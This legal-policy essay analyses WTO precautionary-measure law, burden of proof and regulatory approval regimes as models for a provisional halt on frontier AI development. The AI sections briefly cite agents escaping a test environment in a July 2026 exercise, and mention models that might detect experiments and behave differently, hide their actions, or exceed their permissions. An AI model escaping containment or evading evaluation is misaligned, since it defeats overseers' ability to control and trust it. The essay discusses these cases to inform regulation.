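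The missing study would not have been difficult. The experts thought that if variety mattered, it was mainly because some varieties absorb more of the gas, leaving less to kill the larvae. Researchers could measure that absorption directly and, as Ducom pointed out, without using any insects.

This ease also explains why Japan had taken too long. Japan first lifted a ban variety by variety in 1969, for Hawaiian papayas, and did the same for some of the American products in 1978. The panel therefore counted almost 30 years in which Japan could have investigated the general question, and 20 for the fruit in dispute. The legal duty to review began only in January 1995, when the SPS Agreement took effect. The Appellate Body set no fixed number of years, but held that a reasonable period depends on the circumstances, including how hard the missing information is to get and what kind of measure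 it is. Experts had called the study relatively easy, so about four years under the treaty was too long.

### Insufficient evidence and uncertain evidence

Japan invoked Article 5.7 again in the dispute over apples and fire blight, and this time the tribunals had to define "insufficient". According to the WTO's 2003 appeal report, evidence is insufficient when there is too little of it, or it is too poor, for an adequate risk assessment.

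Mercurio and Shao (2010) point out in *A Precautionary Approach to Decision Making* that the treaty uses "sufficient" in two ways. Under the ordinary rule, a tribunal considers whether the evidence is sufficient to support the restriction. Under Article 5.7, it considers whether the evidence is sufficient to assess the risk. If there is enough evidence to assess the risk but not enough to support a restriction, a government can justify neither a permanent ban nor a temporary one. Japan was in this situation with its restrictions on apples, because there was plenty of good research and most of it suggested that the risk was negligible.

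Japan argued that Article 5.7 should cover both the "new uncertainty" that comes with a newly discovered risk and "unresolved uncertainty", meaning doubts that remain after a great deal of research. The Appellate Body replied that uncertainty and insufficiency are not interchangeable, and that the article applies only when the evidence is insufficient. For example, an assessor who concludes that between one and ten shipments in a million will carry a disease has made an assessment, though an uncertain one, so the article does not apply. It would apply if the assessor had no idea how the disease spreads and so could not assess the risk.

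In its ruling, the Appellate Body accepted that evidence may still be insufficient even after scientists have done a lot of research, if that research hasn't produced reliable results. Japan lost because the panel had found some 200 years of studies and practical experience of fire blight, and the experts had expressed "strong and increasing confidence" in this evidence.

Disagreement among experts does not meet the test either. Prevost (2005) calls insufficient evidence the trigger for Article 5.7 and, in a passage that Mercurio and Shao quote, excludes controversies in which proper risk assessments reach conflicting results. A government facing such a controversy doesn't need Article 5.7, because it can base an ordinary measure on a respectable minority view.

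The Appellate Body gave no criteria for when evidence is reliable enough, and the standard is still unclear. *Can Article 5.7 of the WTO SPS Agreement be a Model* (Niu, 2007) discusses a proposal by Winickoff and colleagues that reliability depends partly on what a community cares about. Under this proposal, a large body of research would be insufficient if it ignored the risk people were worried about. Niu likes that this would give the public a say, but fears that governments could then justify almost any temporary measure.

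### Europe's stop on genetically modified crops

In *EC – Biotech*, a case brought by the United States, Canada and Argentina in 2003, a WTO panel reviewed Europe's general halt on approving new genetically modified crops and a set of national bans on crops that the European Communities had already approved.

European law required approval before anyone could sell such a crop, and approvals stopped in June 1999. No law or formal decision ordered this. Denmark, France, Greece, Italy and Luxembourg had declared that they would block new approvals until Europe adopted rules on labelling and tracing the products, so the stop was an informal conditional halt. The Europeans told the panel that no moratorium existed. UNCTAD summarizes their case as a defence of the right to admit these products only after carefully assessing the risks.

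The panel found in September 2006 that a de facto moratorium had existed between June 1999 and August 2003, according to USTR's *Measures Affecting the Approval and Marketing of Biotech Products*. The moratorium had applied to every pending application, and InforMEA adds that the five governments, the European Commission or both had maintained it through action or inaction.

The panel regarded the moratorium as a decision about procedure, because it delayed the final decisions on crops without rejecting any of them. The rules on risk assessment and Article 5.7 therefore did not apply to it. The panel instead applied the duty to complete approval procedures without undue delay, set out in Article 8 and Annex C of the treaty, and ruled that the Europeans had broken it.

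The Europeans had argued that the science was complex and still developing. The panel accepted that regulators may be cautious, but not that they may delay a decision for as long as they remain cautious, because the duty to avoid undue delay would then mean nothing. A regulator that lacks evidence can refuse an application and reconsider it later, approve the product for a limited time or under conditions, or adopt a provisional measure, which carries duties of research and review. The moratorium had allowed European governments to keep the crops out without giving testable reasons.

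Some campaigners took comfort from this. The Oakland Institute's *Summary of the conclusions and recommendations*, written about the interim report, argues that the panel had only faulted Europe for not applying its own rules, and had left countries free to regulate strictly or to reject a crop. That is a fair reading of the ruling on the moratorium, but the panel also rejected the national bans, which were outright restrictions.

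Six countries (Austria, France, Germany, Greece, Italy and Luxembourg) had together adopted nine bans or restrictions on particular kinds of maize and oilseed rape. European law allowed such safeguards provisionally, even for approved crops. Vecchione recounts in *Is It Possible to Provide Evidence of Insufficient Evidence?* that the six governments found the existing studies unconvincing and in need of further evaluation. But Europe's scientific committees had already assessed these crops and found them safe. The panel reasoned that if the committees could assess the risk, the evidence was sufficient for an assessment, so Article 5.7 did not apply. The bans therefore needed risk assessments to support them, and they had none.

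Mercurio and Shao find this result unsettling. It meant that once a European body had completed an assessment, a more cautious country could hardly ever argue that the evidence was insufficient, even if the assessment had not examined what worried that country. It also left little room to take later discoveries into account.

### When settled evidence becomes insufficient again

The Appellate Body dealt with both problems two years later, in the second dispute about hormones in beef. After losing the first dispute, the Europeans had funded new research and produced three risk assessments between 1999 and 2002. In 2003 they banned oestradiol permanently and the other five hormones provisionally, arguing that the assessments showed risks but important data were missing. The United States and Canada were not persuaded and kept their trade retaliation in place, so the Europeans brought the case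 known as *US – Continued Suspension* against them.

The panel sided with the United States and Canada on the five hormones. International standards already existed for most of them, and the WTO's 2008 appeal report explains that the panel took this to mean there had been enough evidence to assess the risk. The panel held that this evidence could become insufficient only if a "critical mass" of new findings called the fundamentals of existing knowledge into question. It also held that the amount of risk a government is willing to accept does not affect whether the evidence is sufficient.

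The Appellate Body reversed the panel on all these points. It thought the critical mass test was too inflexible, because a government might have to wait for a scientific revolution before acting. Under its ruling, credible new evidence is enough if it casts doubt on whether the older research still permits a sufficiently objective assessment of the risk. An international standard is strong evidence that such an assessment is possible, but a government may rebut it.

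Whether the evidence is sufficient can also depend on a government's level of protection. A government that accepts less risk than the international standard allows may have to answer questions that the people who wrote the standard could leave alone. For example, a study may be large enough to show that fewer than one consumer in a thousand falls ill, which would satisfy some governments, but provide almost no evidence about a risk of one in a million.

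The Europeans did not win outright. The Appellate Body found fault with how the panel had chosen its experts and reviewed the science, but it could not determine for itself whether the evidence on the five hormones was insufficient. Vecchione observes that governments invoking the precautionary principle before the WTO had never succeeded, and thinks this is partly because they have the awkward burden of producing evidence that there is not enough evidence. The 2008 ruling lightened that burden, but it is still unclear how a government would meet it.

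### Interim orders by courts

Courts also issue orders called provisional measures, which have little in common with measures under Article 5.7 beyond the name. In the *Southern Bluefin Tuna* cases of 1999, Australia and New Zealand asked the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea to stop Japan from catching extra tuna under an experimental fishing program. Japan said the program would reduce scientific uncertainty about whether the depleted stock was recovering. The other two countries thought the extra catch endangered the stock.

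The tribunal said it could not conclusively assess the scientific evidence, but it ordered the three countries to keep to their last agreed catch limits. None of them could fish experimentally unless the others agreed or the catch counted against its own quota. The judges acted because the matter was urgent, and the order was meant to last only until an arbitral tribunal could decide the dispute. In 2000 that tribunal found that it had no jurisdiction and revoked the order. A court's interim order depends on a pending case and ends with it, whereas a government can adopt a measure under Article 5.7 on its own authority and keep it as long as it meets the four requirements.

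A court could use such an order to stop one training run while it heard a lawsuit about that run. A halt on a whole class of AI systems would probably last much longer than any lawsuit, so Article 5.7 is the better model for such a halt.

### A provisional halt on AI

Niu suggests that governments could use the four requirements outside trade law, because the treaties that mention the precautionary principle set no legal conditions for invoking it. Frontier AI is a difficult case for this suggestion.

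The requirement that evidence be insufficient favors the broadest proposals. Under the ordinary rule, the lack of evidence about how people would cope with a superintelligent system counts against a general ban. Here it supports the ban, because it suggests that an adequate risk assessment isn't possible yet. A narrower halt, on agents like those that escaped from OpenAI's exercise in July 2026, is harder to justify on this ground. The more researchers learn about such agents, the harder it becomes to claim that nobody can assess their risks, and the government would have to assess them.

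Supporters of a broad halt would need to show more than that Amodei and Lifland disagree about how long alignment will take, because such disagreement is uncertainty or controversy rather than insufficient evidence. They would also have trouble arguing that the evidence is too thin for an assessment while putting the chance of extinction at 10 percent, since a challenger would say that anyone who can give a figure has made an assessment. Their best answer is probably that the figure is a personal judgment with no accepted method behind it, but then they can't rely on it much elsewhere in the argument.

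AI companies also assess their own models, and a company could cite a favorable assessment much as the biotech complainants cited Europe's scientific committees. After *US – Continued Suspension*, that assessment would not be conclusive. If agents left a test environment that an assessment had concluded they could not leave, a regulator could reasonably treat that conclusion as unsettled without waiting for a critical mass of escapes.

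The requirement a halt would most easily meet is that it be based on available information. Lang (2008), in *Provisional measures under Article 5.7 of the WTO's Agreement*, describes this as a need for at least some evidence of potential risk, and the July incident provides some. The incident is weaker evidence for any particular limit, so in the treaty proposed by Scher and colleagues, a limit on training would be easier to justify than the specific figure of 10^24 operations.

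Most current proposals are weakest on actively seeking evidence. The data center bill's quarterly reports would not be germane, since they leave out how AI models behave. The Future of Life Institute's statement does not make anyone responsible for producing the science it requires. The department in the superintelligence bill would at least review companies' plans and models, but a regulator that relied only on what companies submit would repeat Japan's mistake. Companies would design their studies to pass the review. Unless someone also studied the review requirement itself, the regulator might never find out whether the review detects dangerous models or whether the threshold for requiring one is in the right place.

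The same bill's permanent ban is not a provisional measure, and its temporary pause does not depend on what anyone learns. If the department left applications unanswered for years after the pause ended, the result would closely resemble the European moratorium. A clear refusal with reasons would be easier to defend than the delay.

### Looking for evidence during a halt

A duty to seek evidence seems odd when the halt prevents anyone from building the systems in question. Japan could have tested fruit at any time without letting in any moths, but Amodei argues that halting AI development too early may leave researchers with little worth studying.

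Much of the relevant evidence does not require a new and stronger model, so the problem is smaller than it first appears. Ducom's advice about the gas applies fairly well here. If researchers can identify what makes a system dangerous, they may be able to measure that factor without creating the danger. Suppose the worry is that training produces unintended aims more often as models grow. Under the draft treaty, regulators could still approve a series of models trained in the same way at 10^22, 10^23 and just under 10^24 operations, and researchers could measure how often such aims appear in each. Researchers could also examine the larger models that already exist.

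A steady trend across the series would give researchers some basis for predicting what happens at the next size up, but a sudden jump would be a reason not to predict anything. Researchers could learn little from either result about a system far beyond today's, particularly if that system could recognize the experiment and behave differently. Such experiments can provide evidence about the earlier steps toward a loss of control, but hardly any about whether people could recover from one.

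To go further, someone would have to build a somewhat stronger model under guard, as an exception to the halt. The tuna dispute had the same difficulty, since Japan's research involved catching more tuna, which was what the other countries feared. The tribunal ordered that the experimental catch count against the quota, so that research could not add to the total. An AI coalition could likewise allow a fixed amount of computing for experimental runs above the limit. The comparison is imperfect because catching a tonne of tuna does the same limited damage whoever does it, while one sufficiently dangerous model could do all the harm that the halt was meant to prevent. Each exception would therefore need its own assessment, and each model could be only slightly stronger than the last.

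A government could meet the legal duty without doing any of this, because it only has to seek relevant information, not find it. This is sensible, since nobody can promise scientific results, but it means a halt could satisfy Article 5.7 for a very long time while the main question remained unanswered.

### A review clock

Under the rule that a reasonable period depends on how hard the information is to get, an AI halt should probably have several deadlines instead of one. Researchers could probably learn within months whether a company's monitoring catches existing agents that try to leave a test environment. A study of how unintended aims change with scale would need new training runs and might take a year or two. Any deadline for learning whether people could regain control of a superintelligent system would be a guess, and the review could only consider whether a useful study had become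 possible.

Because the field moves quickly, an incident or an important new result should be able to start a review before its scheduled date, whether it suggests more danger or less. Reviews should cover the limits as well as the evidence, since better algorithms could soon make a cautious threshold too loose.

The hardest choice is what to do when the government misses a deadline or does no research. Under the case law, the measure then loses the protection of Article 5.7 and will usually be illegal. Lang thinks this is a mistake, because a government is entitled to act when the evidence is insufficient and there is some sign of danger, and its failure to do research does not make the product safer. Lang would keep the measure in force, treat the missing research as a separate breach, and let a tribunal order the government to do it.

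If a halt on AI development expires whenever a review is late, officials who dislike it can end it by doing nothing, and a legislature can end it by refusing to fund the research. If the halt continues until the review is done, officials who like it can prolong it by delaying the review. Anyone who thinks that wrongly lifting the halt would be far worse than wrongly keeping it should prefer Lang's rule, but the rule only works if somebody can compel the review. A court or an outside scientific body could have that power. On the draft treaty's Executive Council, neither the United States nor China could easily force the other to look at the evidence.

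### Do temporary halts become permanent?

Opponents of provisional measures say the measures tend to last. The United States told the panel in the fruit case that it "strains credulity" to call a 50-year-old measure provisional. Europe's 2003 provisional ban on five hormones was still in place two decades later. Officials have an incentive to keep a restriction, because they take the blame if they lift it and something goes wrong, while the people who would have gained from lifting it may never know what they missed. Companies might also stop paying for safety research if they saw no prospect of using the results.

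The reply is that the duty to review exists to prevent this, and Japan's defeat shows that it can. Japan could not keep its testing rule just because the question was unresolved, since it had made no serious attempt to resolve it. A halt without such a duty, like the one in the Future of Life Institute's statement, would leave its opponents with nothing comparable to enforce.

But the Japanese rule was decades old when the United States brought its case, and a review duty that depends on a lawsuit protects only those able and willing to sue. The *EC – Biotech* panel took about three years to report. An AI company that waited that long for a ruling would be defending an obsolete model.

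The duty also works best where the missing study is easy to do, as it was for fruit. If a government funds good research on controlling superintelligent systems and the results remain unreliable, the evidence is still insufficient by the Appellate Body's definition. The government has met its duty and may renew the halt. Supporters would say this is right, because nobody has yet shown the systems to be safe. For a developer, the effect is much the same as a permanent ban, although the regular reviews would at least show which questions researchers had answered and which ones still kept the halt in place.

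## Who has to prove safety or danger

The rules on burden of proof determine whether the government or the developer has to resolve the uncertainty. This matters because a government that may renew a halt for as long as the evidence is insufficient loses little by waiting, while a developer who wants to start work loses something every month. In a trade dispute, whoever challenges a restriction must first show that something is wrong with it. In an approval system, such as the one for new drugs, the maker must prove the case for a product before anyone may sell it. A halt on AI could involve both arrangements at different times.

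### The challenger goes first

The panel in the first hormones dispute thought that a government restricting trade should generally have to justify the restriction. It pointed out that many duties in the SPS Agreement begin with the words "Members shall ensure", and that a government must explain its measure to a trading partner that asks. Because the agreement presumes that measures conforming to international standards are lawful, the panel also inferred that a government departing from those standards must prove its case.

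The WTO's Appellate Body rejected all of this in 1998. It saw no logical connection between a duty to ensure something and a duty to prove it in litigation. The treaty lets governments choose more protection than international standards provide, and the Appellate Body thought a special burden on those that do could penalize them. It said the panel should have begun by asking, for each article of the treaty, whether the United States and Canada had made a prima facie case that the ban broke it. The Europeans had to answer only if the two countries had made that case. The Europeans still lost, because they had no adequate risk assessment.

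The treaty makes it easier to prove that a government has no scientific basis for a measure. Article 5.8 allows an exporting country to ask for the reasons behind a restriction. In the dispute over Japan's tests for each variety of fruit, the Appellate Body observed that a government's failure to produce studies in response to such a request strongly suggests that it has none.

The burden of proof can still decide a case. In the same dispute, the experts suggested measuring how much gas each variety absorbed, and the panel ruled that this was a milder alternative to Japan's tests. The Appellate Body reversed the ruling because the United States had never argued the point. A panel may use experts to understand a party's arguments, but not to make new arguments for that party. The WTO appeal report on Japanese apples describes the panel's error as relying on expert evidence to rule for a complainant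 that had not established its own case.

The apples dispute also settled how much a challenger has to disprove. Japan argued that the United States must address every hypothesis behind the restrictions, including unlikely and purely theoretical ones, and show that each carried a negligible risk. The Appellate Body disagreed, finding that evidence about the mature, symptomless apples the United States normally exported was enough for a prima facie case. If Japan wanted to argue that infected apples might be exported by mistake and spread the disease, it had to prove this, because whoever asserts a fact must supply the evidence.

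Japan also argued that caution was reasonable because fire blight had crossed oceans before by routes nobody had traced, and that the United States had failed to prove this history irrelevant. The Appellate Body held that the panel did not have to adopt Japan's approach to the evidence over the experts' views. Supporters of an AI halt may argue similarly that a superintelligent system would escape by a route nobody has thought of. Under the trade rules, that argument alone would probably not be enough against a challenger with good evidence about the known routes. But a challenger defending superintelligence would have nothing comparable to the long experience that the fire blight experts could draw on.

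### Who proves that evidence is insufficient?

It is less clear who bears the burden of proof when a government relies on Article 5.7, the exception for provisional measures. Japan invoked the article in both of its fruit disputes, and the tribunals put the burden on Japan to show that it applied. Japan didn't contest this in its apples appeal, so the Appellate Body didn't need to examine the question.

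The *EC – Biotech* panel took a different view in 2006, treating Article 5.7 as a right that governments have rather than an exception they must plead. On this reading, the ordinary duty to base a measure on a risk assessment applies only where Article 5.7 does not. A complaining country must therefore make a prima facie case that the measure satisfies neither that duty nor Article 5.7.

Oliva (2006) examines what follows from treating the article as an autonomous right, including this shift of the burden of proof to the complaining party. Oliva also notes early hopes that the ruling would help governments defend precautionary decisions. Vecchione doubts that calling the article a right changes much, because the conditions attached to it make it work like an exception in practice.

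The WTO had a chance to resolve the disagreement in *Korea – Radionuclides*. After the accident at Japan's Fukushima Dai-ichi nuclear plant in March 2011, South Korea required extra tests on some Japanese food. In 2013, after reports of leaks at the plant, it extended the tests and banned all fishery products from eight Japanese prefectures. Japan challenged these measures as discriminatory and stricter than necessary, but did not claim that they broke Article 5.7. Korea said the measures were provisional. It argued that Japan bore the burden of proof under that article and had not raised it, so the panel had to presume that the measures complied.

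According to the WTO panel report, if complainants had the burden of proof, any government could escape several duties simply by calling its measure provisional, and every complainant would have to spend time disproving a defence that might never come up. The panel therefore put the burden on Korea, relying on the rule that whoever asserts something must prove it. It accepted that evidence was insufficient just after the accident, when regulators did not know what the plant had released, but not that it was still insufficient when Korea adopted the later measures. It also found that Korea had announced a review in 2014 and never finished it.

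In 2019 the WTO's Appellate Body declared these findings "moot and of no legal effect". Korea had cited Article 5.7 only to help interpret the rules that Japan did invoke, not to excuse its measures, so the panel had exceeded its mandate by deciding whether Korea complied with it. The Appellate Body saw no need to consider Korea's appeal on the burden of proof, and the question of who bears that burden is still open.

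The panel's answer seems the better one for a halt on AI. A government that says the evidence is insufficient has presumably looked for it, and can say which studies it examined and what they failed to establish. Otherwise a challenger, without knowing which gaps worried the government, would have to prove that an adequate assessment was possible. Proving that evidence is lacking is still awkward, but naming the missing information can make it easier. Korea did this quite well, listing, among other things, the types and amounts of radioactive material released and the quantities in the seabed. But the experts thought most of this information unnecessary, because testing food directly is the best way to find out what it contains.

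### Precaution and the burden of proof

Some lawyers argue that the precautionary principle reverses the burden of proof, so that whoever proposes a risky activity must prove it safe. Argentina made this argument before the International Court of Justice in *Pulp Mills on the River Uruguay* (2010). Uruguay had authorized two pulp mills on a river that forms the border between the countries, and one of them had begun operating. Argentina said the treaty governing the river took a precautionary approach, and that Uruguay therefore had to prove the mill would not cause significant environmental damage.

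The court accepted that a precautionary approach might help to interpret the treaty, but held that it did not reverse the burden of proof. Argentina had to prove the facts it relied on, although the court expected Uruguay to provide evidence that only Uruguay possessed. The court found that Uruguay had broken its duties to notify and consult, but that Argentina had not proved harmful pollution.

A country that sued to stop a neighbour's training run could expect a similar answer unless a treaty put the burden of proof on the neighbour. An AI agreement would have to include that rule explicitly, as laws on drugs, reactors and pesticides do.

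### Approval systems

| System | Who must prove it | What the applicant must prove | How strong the proof must be |
|---|---|---|---|
| US drug approval | The drug company | The drug is safe and effective for the uses on its label | For effectiveness, substantial evidence from adequate and well-controlled studies; for safety, adequate tests by all reasonably applicable methods |
| US nuclear licensing | The company that wants to build or run the plant | The plant will adequately protect public health and safety | Reasonable assurance |
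| EU pesticide approval | The manufacturer of the active substance | Products containing it have no harmful effect on health and no unacceptable effect on the environment | Current scientific and technical knowledge supports that expectation |

Since 1962, US law has required drug companies to prove that a drug is effective as well as safe. For decades the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) generally took substantial evidence of effectiveness to mean at least two convincing trials, though since 1997 the law has also let it accept one trial with confirmatory evidence. Under the usual statistical threshold, a useless drug has about a 2.5 percent chance of appearing to work in a single trial and about a 1 in 1,600 chance (0.025 × 0.025) of appearing to work in two independent trials.

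That figure holds only if the company ran just two trials. If it ran ten and showed the FDA the best two, a useless drug would have about a 1 in 40 chance of producing two successes. The law therefore requires companies to submit full reports of their investigations, including the failures. An AI regulator that put the burden of proof on developers would need the same rule for safety tests, since developers can often repeat a test far more cheaply than drug companies can repeat a trial.

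Safety has no comparable statistical threshold. The FDA must refuse a drug if the company has not tested it adequately, but accepts serious side effects when the benefits are large enough. It may approve a cancer drug with side effects that would rule out a headache pill.

In nuclear licensing, the applicant must persuade the Nuclear Regulatory Commission that there is reasonable assurance of adequate protection. A federal appeals court held in *Union of Concerned Scientists v. NRC* (1987) that adequate protection allows some risk, but that the commission may not consider cost when it decides what adequate protection requires. The commission has declined to equate reasonable assurance with 95 percent confidence or any other figure. In a contested hearing, the applicant generally must show that its case is more likely right than wrong.

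This last standard is less weak for a reactor than it sounds, because the claim the applicant has to prove is demanding. But the strength of the proof matters too. Suppose an applicant claims that the chance of a serious accident is 1 in 10,000 a year. The regulator is 51 percent sure that this is right, but sees a 49 percent chance that the risk is 1 in 100. The overall chance is then about 1 in 200 a year, roughly fifty times what the applicant claimed. A condition for lifting a halt on AI development that specified a tolerable risk, but not how sure the regulator must be, would leave most of the question unanswered.

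Under European pesticide law, the European Commission approves active substances, and national governments authorize each product. The manufacturer submits studies, one country's regulators assess them, and the European Food Safety Authority organizes a review by other countries' regulators. The first approval normally lasts no more than ten years, after which the manufacturer must apply again and show that the substance meets the current criteria.

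Some properties can disqualify a pesticide without a full comparison of risks. For example, the Commission cannot approve a substance classified in the highest categories for causing genetic mutations, however carefully farmers would use it. The ban on "superintelligence precursor characteristics" in the Sanders and Casar bill works similarly, because a developer could not exempt a model with such a characteristic by proving that its safeguards were excellent.

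### Getting permission to produce the evidence

None of these systems could work if applicants had to prove safety before doing anything. A drug company may begin human trials 30 days after submitting laboratory and animal results, unless the FDA objects. It usually starts with a few dozen volunteers and moves to larger groups if the results are good. At each stage the company needs only enough evidence to justify the next one.

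Nuclear regulators traditionally issued one permit to build a plant and a later licence to run it. The Supreme Court upheld this arrangement in *Power Reactor Development Co. v. International Union of Electrical Workers* (1961). The company wanted to build an experimental reactor between Detroit and Toledo, and the government's advisory committee had said there was not yet enough information to be confident that it could operate safely there. The regulator let construction begin anyway, on the understanding that the company would have to settle the remaining questions before running the reactor.

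The majority accepted that the company was building at its own risk. Justice William O. Douglas dissented, arguing that once a company had spent millions on a plant, the pressure to let it operate would be hard to resist. The reactor, Fermi 1, received its licence, and in 1966 some of its fuel melted after a loose piece of metal blocked the coolant. The accident released no dangerous amount of radiation outside the plant. It shows that a regulator can find reasonable assurance of safety and still miss an important fault, though it doesn't prove that Douglas was right about the pressure.

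The superintelligence bill has two similar stages, a plan review before development and a final approval before deployment. Douglas's objection applies here too, since a company that had paid for a very large training run would press hard for permission to use the result. Unlike an unfuelled reactor, a trained model may also be dangerous before anyone deploys it. The company's own staff may use it for research, thieves may copy it, or it may act on its own during testing. A regulator would therefore need most of its evidence at the first stage, when the developer has the least to show because the model does not yet exist. Developing models in small steps, as in drug trials, would ease this problem because each model would provide evidence about the next.

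### When a regulator withdraws permission

The burden of proof changes again after approval. US law lets the FDA withdraw a drug if new evidence means it is no longer shown to be safe, a test that falls between proof of danger and proof of safety. *Hess & Clark v. FDA* (1974) concerned DES, a synthetic hormone that farmers implanted in livestock. A federal appeals court held that the FDA must first produce some evidence connecting the residues in meat to a question of safety. The manufacturer then has to prove that the drug is safe.

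European judges reached a similar position in *Artegodan* (2002). In 1996 the European Commission had let several appetite suppressants used to treat obesity stay on the market with new restrictions. In 2000 it ordered governments to withdraw them. The data on the drugs' effectiveness had not changed, but experts had come to think that an obesity drug should work over the long term.

The court now known as the EU General Court annulled the withdrawal, mainly because the Commission had no power to order it, but the court also examined the evidence. The judges said that an authority that wants to withdraw an authorization bears the burden of proof, and that the company holding the authorization does not have to keep proving its case. The authority can meet this burden with "solid and convincing evidence" that raises reasonable doubts, even if scientific uncertainty remains, and it does not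 have to prove that the drug is harmful or useless. A new standard of medical practice is not enough unless it is based on new data or information. The Court of Justice upheld the annulment in 2003 solely because the Commission lacked the power to order the withdrawal, so it neither endorsed nor rejected the lower court's reasoning about evidence.

*Bayer CropScience* shows how an authority can meet such a burden. In 2013 the Commission restricted three neonicotinoid insecticides because of the danger to bees. The European Food Safety Authority had found that some uses posed high risks and that data on others were missing. Bayer argued that the Commission lacked the new knowledge it needed to reopen the approvals. In 2018 the General Court held that the Commission had to prove that the substances no longer met the criteria for approval. The court also held that the Commission could do this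 by showing that later scientific or regulatory developments had undermined the original conclusion.

The Court of Justice dismissed Bayer's appeal in May 2021. It confirmed that the Commission may review an approval at any time and may restrict a substance when studies are inconclusive but real harm remains likely if the risk materializes. The Commission did not have to wait for scientists to measure the full effect on bee colonies.

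These cases suggest treating AI models already in use differently from models nobody has trained. A regulator that wanted to withdraw an existing model would first need evidence of a problem, such as an escape from a test environment or a newly discovered ability to hide its actions. The developer would then have to answer that evidence. A general loss of confidence among researchers would resemble the change of medical opinion in *Artegodan*, and might not be enough unless new results explained it.

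### May a regulator change what it asks for?

A developer who carries the burden of proof needs to know what evidence will satisfy the regulator. Two makers of flavoured e-cigarette liquids complained that the FDA had changed what evidence it required, and their case reached the US Supreme Court as *FDA v. Wages and White Lion Investments* (2025). Under a 2009 law, a company must show that selling a new tobacco product would be "appropriate for the protection of the public health". The FDA rejected the two companies' applications because they lacked strong evidence that the added benefit to adult smokers of flavoured products over tobacco-flavoured ones outweighed the danger of attracting young people. It said such evidence would most likely come from randomized trials or studies that followed users over time.

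The companies said the FDA's earlier guidance had led them to believe they would not need such studies. A federal appeals court agreed and accused the agency of wasting applicants' efforts. The Supreme Court unanimously set that decision aside. It found that the guidance had never committed the FDA to accepting weaker evidence, so the refusals were consistent enough with what the agency had said. An agency may also change its position if it acknowledges the change, gives good reasons and considers whether people have seriously relied on the old one.

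The Supreme Court left one of the companies' arguments open. The FDA had told applicants that their plans to keep the products away from young people would be critical, but then did not read the plans. The Court sent the case back for the lower court to decide whether that mistake was harmless.

An AI regulator would almost certainly need to change its requirements, since a test that is informative for one generation of models may be useless for the next. The ruling allows such changes, but it also gives agencies a reason to keep their guidance vague, because vague guidance contains fewer commitments that they could be held to. This is bad for a conditional halt, because developers have less reason to pay for safety research if they suspect that the regulator will ask for something else when they finish. A regulator could reduce the problem by approving a study's design in advance and agreeing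 to accept its result unless new evidence shows that the design was flawed. If Congress wrote the condition for lifting the halt into a statute, the regulator could refine the evidence it requested but could not replace the condition.

### Adopting a halt and lifting it

The burden of proof can fall on different parties when a halt is imposed and when it is lifted. A government that imposes a halt may have to defend it with evidence of danger, as in the trade cases. Once the halt is in force, a developer may have to prove that the condition for lifting it has been met. If both standards are high, a wide range of evidence will meet neither, and the rule already in place will stand.

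Suppose a government may adopt a halt only if it shows that development is more likely than not to be unsafe, and a developer can end the halt only by showing that the probability that it is unsafe is below 1 percent. If the best estimate is 10 percent, then on the same evidence a country without a halt cannot adopt one and a country with a halt cannot lift it.

This gap is hard to justify by the harm from each error. The threshold in the formula D / (D + H) depends on the losses from delay and from disaster, not on whether a halt already exists. Someone who thinks a 10 percent danger is too high to lift a halt should usually think it high enough to adopt one. There may be other reasons for the gap, such as the burden of repeatedly changing the rules or a belief that governments should have to justify any new prohibition, but supporters of the gap should state them. The European approach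 leaves a smaller gap, since an authority can restrict a product on solid evidence that raises doubts about it, and the manufacturer must remove those doubts to get a new approval.

Most existing proposals don't specify who would bear the burden of proof for lifting a halt. The Future of Life Institute's prohibition would continue until a consensus formed, so in practice anyone who wanted to build superintelligence would have to help create that consensus. Under the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, anyone who wanted to resume development would have to persuade the Executive Council.

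The main argument for making developers prove safety is that they have information others lack. They know how they trained a model, what it did in internal tests and how they plan to use it. Outsiders can learn these things only if the developer cooperates or the law requires disclosure. Developers would also profit from permission, so it seems fair for them to pay for the evidence, and the requirement would give them a reason to produce research that might otherwise go unfunded. If regulators had to prove danger instead, a company could benefit from not examining its own models too closely.

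A strict rule that developers must prove safety could protect the firms already in the lead, because large companies can pay for extensive studies more easily than small ones or universities. Developers might also design tests their models will pass. A regulator could leave the burden of proof with the developer but choose independent testers and have the developer pay for them.

Opponents of a halt also object that nobody can prove a negative. Science can never exclude every possible harm, as the hormones ruling recognized, so a developer required to do so would always fail.

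Approval systems require proof only of bounded claims. A drug company's proof covers a particular drug, at stated doses, for the uses on the label. A pesticide manufacturer can get its substance approved by showing that at least one representative use meets the criteria. A nuclear operator makes its case for one design at one site. An AI developer could likewise make a bounded claim, for example that a named model, running on the developer's own servers with no access to its own code, would be very unlikely to copy itself elsewhere during the next six months. Evidence could support or undermine that claim. The developer could present it in a safety case, which is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use and setting.

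Bounded claims are weaker for general-purpose AI because people put it to new uses all the time. Approved drugs have a similar problem, since doctors may prescribe them for uses their makers never tested. The regulator would have to limit a model's new uses or ask for evidence that covered them.

A superintelligent system might not stay within the limits set for it. The operator of a nuclear reactor licensed for a site in Michigan doesn't have to prove that the reactor will stay there, but a developer who promised that a superintelligent system would keep to its permissions would be assuming what people who fear such systems want proved.

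## How much risk must be shown and how closely judges check the science

Whoever carries the burden of proof also needs to know how large a risk matters and how closely judges will examine the evidence for it. Close review of every study can make even a low threshold hard to meet, and a high threshold does little to constrain a regulator if judges accept whatever it tells them about the science. American courts dealt with both questions between 1976 and 1991, in cases about leaded gasoline, benzene, foam insulation and asbestos.

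### Suggestive evidence and significant risk

In 1973 the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) ordered refiners to cut the lead in gasoline in steps, to an average of half a gram per gallon. The Clean Air Act let the agency act against additives whose emissions "will endanger" public health. Manufacturers said this required proof of actual harm, or at least of probable harm. Such proof was hard to get because people also took in lead from food and old paint, there was no comparison group breathing lead-free air, and scientists could not ethically give volunteers enough lead to make them ill.

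In *Ethyl Corporation v. Environmental Protection Agency* (1976), five of nine D.C. Circuit judges sided with the agency. They reasoned that people can be in danger without being hurt. Danger depends on both probability and severity, so a small chance of a grave harm can justify action, just as a large chance of a lesser harm can.

The agency had three kinds of evidence. Its scientists calculated how much airborne lead, on top of the lead in an ordinary diet, would raise an average man's blood lead to a level they regarded as a warning sign. They found that much in the air of some large cities. Population studies showed that within a city, people who breathed more lead had more of it in their blood. The pattern disappeared when researchers compared one city with another, probably because diets varied. Two laboratory experiments measured or controlled what the volunteers ate. They had few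 subjects, but airborne lead reached the volunteers' blood in about the amounts the calculation predicted.

The court accepted these "inconclusive but suggestive" results because studies that suggest the same conclusion support each other. That reasoning works when the studies have different weaknesses, as these did, but ten studies with the same weakness would be little better evidence than one.

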